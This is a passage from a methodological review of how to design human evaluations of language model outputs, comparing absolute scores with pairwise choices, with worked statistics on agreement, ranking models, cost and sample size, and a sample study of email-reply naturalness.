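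It is less clear why the two tasks give different results. In one example, workers who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while workers who scored the answers marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. But the paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with denser answers getting higher scores, so we can't tell whether dense answers do better when workers compare answers or when they score them.

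*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) shows that average scores can put two systems in the wrong order even if the rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose a rater values each text somewhere between 0 and 5, then rounds up to a whole number to score it. Every text from system X is worth 3.0 and scores 3. Half of system Y's texts are worth 2.1 and score 3, and the other half are worth 3.1 and score 4. X's texts are worth more on average (3.0 against 2.6), but Y has the higher average score (3.5 against 3). Rounding can reverse the order like this only if the true averages are less than one point apart, as they often are for a new system and its predecessor.

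Direct choices would not have shown which system was better here either, because X would win half of the comparisons and lose half. A choice doesn't record how much better a text is, so a system can win most of its comparisons and still be the worse one to use if it occasionally fails disastrously.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking people about whole systems instead. Ninety crowd workers read five stories from each of four sizes of GPT-3 and five by human writers. They then estimated the chance that one source was a better writer than another, and scored the stories from 1 to 5. The estimates produced all five results the researchers expected, compared with only two for the scores.

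This count makes the scores look worse than they were. In two of the three failures, the larger GPT-3 model scored higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the third, workers scored the largest GPT-3 model higher than the human writers. The researchers had expected no difference because readers in an earlier study couldn't tell the two apart, but people who can't identify the author may still prefer one set of stories. Unlike scoring, the new task has workers both compare and judge whole systems, so we can't attribute its results to comparison alone.

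### When a confident tone wins

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used four open language models as judges to test whether irrelevant features affect direct comparisons or separate scoring more. After a judge had chosen between two answers, another model rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing the facts. The judge then switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of direct comparisons, but only 9% of the time when it scored the answers separately.

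The judges also evaluated pairs of answers that followed all of their formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style. The judges' scores were tied for 85% to 93% of these pairs, as they should have been. When comparing the answers directly, the judges called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt offered that option.

A low rate of switching could mean that scores are insensitive, since a judge that gives every answer a 7 never switches. Another test by Tripathi and colleagues makes this unlikely. They paired answers that followed every formatting instruction with answers that broke one, two or three of them. The judges' scores usually identified the better answer, and making the worse one more assertive hardly affected the scores. The same change made direct choices much less accurate, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions.

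However, naturalness isn't as easy to check point by point as formatting is. Tone may also be part of what makes a text natural, so a rater who responds to it isn't necessarily distracted. The study used models as judges instead of human raters, and those models are now old.

These results seem to contradict *JudgmentBench*, in which newer models matched the intended order better when comparing texts, but they could both be right if comparing makes judges respond more strongly to any difference between two texts, relevant or not. Responding to length helped judges in *JudgmentBench* because the texts intended to be better tended to be longer. Tripathi and colleagues gave the appealing feature to the worse answer, so it led judges towards the wrong choice. The lawyers' choices changed in a similar way when the weaker text became the longer one.

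### The same order with lower scores

Repeating a study with new raters shows which results depend on who rated the texts. ReproHum, a project in which many laboratories repeat published human evaluations, did this for a 2022 study of computer-written scientific definitions. In *ReproHum #0033-3*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2024) had two new annotators score the fluency of the same 300 definitions from 1 to 4.

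| System | Average in 2022 | Average in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| SVM-Reranker | 3.71 | 3.02 |
| GeDi | 3.20 | 2.40 |
| DExpert | 2.33 | 1.81 |

The three systems' average scores all fell by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but their order stayed the same. Although luck alone would produce the same order one time in six, the best system's lead over each of the others was again statistically significant, so luck is a poor explanation. The lower scores did not support the original claim that the best system's definitions were close to "very" fluent.

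Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.63 to 0.45 with new annotators, who were outsiders without training. The original pair had been trained, and one of them was an author of the study. One of the new annotators found fluency very ambiguous and counted factual accuracy as part of it. The higher agreement in 2022 may therefore reflect an understanding that the original pair shared from working on the project. The new ratings were less reliable but still good enough to rank the systems.

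*The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) give overviews of the fourth and fifth rounds of the wider reproduction programme. Systems don't always keep the same order when ratings are repeated, as Onderková and colleagues found with the style transfer ratings. Both reproductions used absolute scores, so they can't show whether direct comparisons would have been more reproducible.

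## How should a human evaluation of language model outputs be designed?

Researchers should start with the decision that the ratings will inform. A relative task is enough for choosing between two models, because it directly measures which one writes better. Deciding whether a model's writing is good enough to publish requires an absolute rating, since even the best of several models may write badly. The repeated ratings of scientific definitions, for example, show which system to use but not whether its definitions are fluent enough.

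| Question | Suitable task |
|---|---|
| Which system writes more naturally? | Relative, with outputs from the same prompt |
| Does a system match human writers? | Relative, with a human text for the same prompt |
| Is the writing natural enough to use? | Absolute, with a description of each score |
| Is the writing improving from year to year? | Absolute, with some old texts in every round |
| What is wrong with the writing? | Error marking, or a separate question for each quality |

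If every model improves by the same amount, their win rates against one another stay the same, so relative ratings don't show the improvement. Absolute scores could show it, but this year's raters may be stricter than last year's, so researchers should have each new group of raters score some of the old texts too.

A choice also doesn't show why the rater made it. Yang and colleagues point out that rubrics do record which criteria a text failed, despite their poor results with the lawyers. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences suit comparisons between whole systems, and that researchers interested in a single quality should ask raters about it explicitly.

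### Combining scores and choices

One mixed design has raters score several texts on the same screen. In the translation study by Zouhar and colleagues, this saved time, and each score could still be interpreted on its own because the scale came with descriptions. A score of 85 to 100 meant that the translation was perfectly natural and kept all of the meaning, while 45 to 60 meant uneven naturalness and noticeable inaccuracies. A study of naturalness alone would leave out the parts about meaning. The neighbouring texts affected scores slightly, with a translation getting about half a point less out of 100 when a better one was on the screen. Choosing at random which systems appear together spreads this effect evenly within a study, but scores could still drift between yearly rounds as the neighbouring texts improve.

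Raters can also say how strongly they prefer a text. Song and colleagues gave a translation 1 penalty point if the rater called it worse than the other and 2 if the rater called it much worse. This can show that a system wins narrowly and loses badly, which a plain choice between two texts can't. It also brings back some of the effect of rater severity, because people differ over what counts as "much" worse.

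In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) collected both absolute and relative ratings. Raters saw two chatbot answers one after the other, scored each from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, and then chose one or called a tie. For written answers, the scores were 42 points apart on average when raters chose a winner and 3 points apart when they called a tie. The scores agreed well with the choices, but people who have just scored two texts will probably choose the one they scored higher.

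Reference texts can help anchor the rating scale. Raters could be given short sample texts for each naturalness score, much as PPAINT used sample paintings. The researcher can also mix unlabelled human texts in with the model outputs. An average of 5.5 out of 7 for the outputs looks much better if the human texts average 5.8 than if they average 6.9.

Zhao and colleagues went further and used a few agreed scores to put the experts' choices on the 1-to-5 scale:

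1. For each quality, they picked three to six paintings whose scores the experts agreed on most, at levels 2, 3 and 4.
2. They estimated every painting's position, q, from the experts' choices, while pulling the agreed paintings towards positions that matched their scores.
3. They converted each position into a score with the formula 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(aq + b)), which always gives a result between 1 and 5. They chose a and b to fit the agreed paintings.

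Two methods of estimating q gave scores that differed by 0.157 points on average when both used the paintings with agreed scores, and by 0.282 when neither did. Using these paintings affected the level of the scores but barely changed the order of the paintings. The match between the methods doesn't prove that the level is right, because both used the same choices and the same agreed paintings.

### From choices to a ranking

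Researchers usually turn choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry's paper of 1952. Each system i has a strength uᵢ, and the probability that it beats system j is

P(i beats j) = e^uᵢ / (e^uᵢ + e^uⱼ)

A computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. The method is close to Thurstone's but uses a slightly different curve. Only the difference between two strengths affects the probability, so adding 10 to every strength changes nothing, and the researcher has to fix a zero point. Human writing is a convenient choice. If model B's strength is −0.4 and model A's is −0.8, the formula predicts that B beats A 60% of the time and beats the human text 40% of the time, while A beats the human text 31% of the time.

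The model also predicts results for pairs of systems that raters never compared. If X beats Y three times out of four, and Y beats Z three times out of four, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, so X should beat Z 90% of the time. This works only if a chain of comparisons connects all the systems. It also fails if preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. When raters compare every pair equally often and never call a tie, counting wins ranks the systems in the same order, so the model is most useful for incomplete or uneven comparisons.

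The basic formula does not account for ties. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two language models, counts a tie as both a win and a loss, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). The Davidson model, one of the two methods Zhao and colleagues used, gives ties their own probability. The top of a ranking can depend on very few votes, according to the 2025 paper, so a ranking needs uncertainty intervals.

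Researchers can extend the formula to account for presentation. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French website for comparing chatbots, adds the differences in presentation between the two answers, such as length. This separates a system's strength from its tendency to write long answers. But if the longer answers are better because they cover more, the adjustment also removes some credit for real quality.

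### What each task costs

With k systems, n prompts and r raters per item, scoring every output takes k × n × r scores. Comparing every pair of outputs for the same prompt takes k(k − 1)/2 × n × r choices. The table uses 100 prompts and three raters.

| Systems | Scores | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 300 |
| 3 | 900 | 900 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| 6 | 1,800 | 4,500 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 13,500 |

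If raters compare every pair of systems, the number of choices grows much faster than the number of scores as systems are added, and each choice involves reading two texts. A researcher could instead compare each system only with a human text, which for four systems would take 1,200 choices, the same as the number of scores.

Studies seem to conflict on whether scoring or comparing texts takes longer. The experts in PPAINT spent about 7 hours scoring and 108 hours comparing. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 4.73 minutes to score a text with a rubric and 1.92 minutes to compare two. Song and colleagues estimate that choosing between two translations costs about a third less than marking the errors in each.

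Most of the conflict comes from differences in the number of judgements. PPAINT had 50 paintings in each category but 612 pairs, or 12 times as many. Comparing a pair took about 42 seconds on average, only slightly longer than the 34 seconds it took to score a painting. The lawyers judged three texts for each task, so scoring and pairwise comparison each required three judgements. Song and colleagues compared only the pairs of systems they had chosen in advance, not every possible pair.

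The absolute tasks also differed. PPAINT's experts gave a painting five quick scores, while the lawyers checked a text against as many as 26 criteria and the translators marked every error. A comparison takes little time next to the lawyers' and translators' tasks. Yang and colleagues add that the lawyers may have made comparisons quickly partly because they relied on shortcuts such as length. If the lawyers' times per judgement stayed the same, rubrics and comparisons would take equally long with six systems, and comparisons would take longer with more than six.

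A single 1-to-5 score for naturalness is more like PPAINT's scores than like a legal rubric, so comparisons are unlikely to save time. In PPAINT, one expert's scores took about half an hour and produced a ranking that correlated at 0.79 with the whole panel's. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours and reached 0.86, while three experts' scores took less than an hour and a half in total and reached 0.91. The panel includes the experts being tested, which raises the correlation more for three experts than for one, and scores and comparisons were each checked against a separate panel ranking. Zhao and colleagues could perhaps have used fewer pairs, since a test with a model's choices suggested that the ranking stabilizes well before 612 pairs.

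Raters spend most of their time reading when texts are long, so ranking several texts together is useful because it yields more comparisons per reading. Hwang and colleagues' experts needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three research reports, but each ranking supplied three pairwise comparisons.

### How many raters and how many prompts

The study by Broukhim and colleagues shows how many raters a reliable average needs. About nine people scored each of 200 chatbot answers in writing. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.241, which is poor. If ρ is that figure, the reliability of an average over k raters is

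kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Raters per text | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.76 |

By a common convention, 0.5 is moderate and 0.75 is good, so a text needs about four raters to reach moderate and ten to reach good. The same answers read aloud by a computer voice did slightly better, at 0.81 with nine raters, but the difference could be due to chance. Raters judged overall quality, and judging naturalness may need more or fewer raters.

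These figures are for judging individual texts. A researcher who only wants to compare systems should usually spend the money on more prompts rather than more raters per text. With a budget of 900 scores per system, using 300 prompts with three raters each instead of 100 prompts with nine would make the margin of error on the system's average nearly 30% smaller, if differences between raters act like random noise. Three raters are still enough to measure agreement.

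Broukhim and colleagues also suggest using a model's scores to decide how many people should rate each pair of answers. They propose two raters for pairs that GPT-4o scored far apart, because people agreed more about those, and three for the rest.

For choices between two systems, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number needed for a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level:

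n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the distance between the better system's true win rate and 50%, leaving out ties.

| True win rate | Choices needed, without ties |
|---|---|
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 65% | 117 |
| 70% | 66 |

In the example with four systems, each pair of systems gets 300 choices, apparently enough to detect a win rate of 59.4% or higher. But three raters' choices about the same two texts aren't independent. If their κ is 0.25, the earlier formula for clustered data makes the 300 choices equivalent to about 200 independent ones, enough to detect only a win rate of 61.5% or higher. As Lee stresses, finding no significant difference doesn't show that the systems are equal.

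Lee recommends estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 choices, but such an estimate is unreliable for planning. A win rate of 56% from 50 choices has a margin of error of 14 points, so the true figure could be 45% or 70%. It is safer to decide on the smallest difference that would matter and use the pilot to find problems with the instructions.

A ranking of systems can become stable with fewer raters than it takes to measure the differences between them precisely. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of computer speech in Indian languages, the ranking became stable with 100 to 200 raters, but small differences between systems ranked next to each other were still uncertain.

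### Details that affect agreement

The question should define naturalness, because raters otherwise supply their own definitions. For example, raters asked "How natural is this text?" have to decide whether a typo counts against it. Asking "Could a person have written this?" instead makes it clear that a typo doesn't. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend defining every quality and asking about each one separately. In *RankME*, asking separately mattered as much as the rating method.

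Ties are worth allowing, but in PPAINT, experts who called more ties agreed less with the rest of the panel. Designers could ask raters to reread both texts before calling a tie.

Broukhim and colleagues found that raters slightly favoured whichever answer they saw second. Showing the texts in a different order to different raters cancels this out in the totals, but it can ruin the measure of agreement. When the researchers labelled each choice by position, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.03, compared with 0.23 for the slider scores. Showing everyone the same order would keep the labels consistent but count a shared bias towards one position as agreement. A better method has two steps:

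1. For each pair, randomly call one text X and the other Y. These names stay the same for all raters, who never see them.
2. For each rater, randomly decide which text comes first or appears on the left, and record the choice as X or Y.

The labels X and Y will then be roughly balanced, and a bias towards one position won't look like agreement.

Raters shouldn't know which texts come from a machine. This is a precaution more than a proven way to raise agreement. A rater who knows that a model wrote a text may look harder for faults, and two raters with different opinions of AI may be biased in opposite directions. Names, signatures and stock phrases can reveal a text's origin, so the researcher should either remove them from every text or accept them as part of what raters judge.

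The two texts in a pair should answer the same prompt, and the prompts should be a random sample of the intended use. Picking pairs that differ clearly would raise κ without improving the raters.

Training helps raters use the scale in the same way. Van der Lee and colleagues suggest a practice round with very good and very bad texts. In the smaller experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, clearer guidelines and a tutorial reduced disagreement, but raters took 11% longer on each segment. The practice examples should explain the question rather than teach the researcher's taste, because that would make raters agree more without judging better.

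Careless raters remain a problem, but Van der Lee and colleagues cite evidence that excluding people who fail attention checks can make the sample less representative. A gentler check is to repeat some items, as Zhao and colleagues did with 30 pairs for each expert.

### What to report

A report should give the share of each label and the observed agreement alongside kappa, so that readers can tell whether a low kappa comes from disagreement or from lopsided labels. With invented figures, a report on a relative task might read: "Three raters judged each of 200 pairs. X received 38% of the votes, Y 37% and ties 25%. Observed agreement was 52% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.27 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.35)." Van der Lee and colleagues also ask for an interval and percentage agreement beside the coefficient.

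Other details belong in the paper or its appendix:

- the exact question, the answers on offer and what raters could see
- the number of raters, how the researcher found and trained them, and whether the same people did both tasks
- how the researcher chose the prompts and pairs, coded the choices and treated ties
- the distribution of scores and, if the researcher cut the scale in two, κ at every possible cut
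- every judgement, with anonymous codes for the rater, the text, the system and the position on the screen

The individual judgements matter most because other people can use them to recalculate everything else. The released ratings from the 2019 style transfer study show that averages don't allow this. Van der Lee and colleagues also recommend registering the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting ratings, which would stop a researcher from choosing a threshold after seeing which one gives the best κ.

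### A sample design for naturalness

Suppose a company's staff answer complaints by email, and the company is considering two language models for the job. It wants to know which model sounds more natural and whether the better one sounds natural enough. The first question calls for a relative task and the second for an absolute one.

1. Draw 200 past complaints at random, each with the reply that a member of staff wrote. Have models A and B answer the same complaints, and remove signatures from all 600 replies.
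2. For the relative task, show A's and B's replies to a complaint side by side and ask: "Which reply sounds more like something a person could have written?" Raters can choose either reply or "no difference". Three raters judge each pair, which makes 600 choices.
3. For the absolute task, show one reply at a time, including the staff's, and ask how much it sounds like something a person could have written. Use a seven-point scale with a description of each point, from "no fluent speaker would write this" to "nothing sounds odd". Three raters score each reply, which makes 1,800 scores.
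4. Recruit 60 fluent speakers. Each makes 10 choices and gives 30 scores, all for different complaints, and half of them start with the scores. Everyone scores ten replies from each source, so a strict rater lowers all three averages about equally.
5. Begin with six practice examples, including a human reply with a typo and a correct but stilted one. Near the end, repeat three of the pairs.
6. Randomise the positions and use hidden X and Y labels, as described above.
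7. Before collecting any ratings, write down the rule for the decision. For example, the company might pick the model that wins significantly more choices, and use it only if its average score is clearly less than half a point below the staff's.
8. Calculate the intervals by resampling whole complaints, keeping all the judgements about each one together.

If a quarter of the 600 choices are ties, 450 remain. With a κ of 0.25, these give about as much information as 300 independent choices, more than the 263 needed to detect a win rate of 60%. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error on the difference between two average scores is about 0.2 points, small enough for the half-point rule. Three raters per reply are too few to reliably identify individual bad replies.

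If a choice takes 45 seconds and a score takes 30, each session lasts about half an hour, including five minutes of practice. The sessions take 30 hours in total and cost about $360 before fees, at the $12 an hour that Broukhim and colleagues paid. If B wins 62% of the choices against A but its replies score an average of 1.1 points lower than the staff's, B is the better model, but the staff should keep writing the replies.
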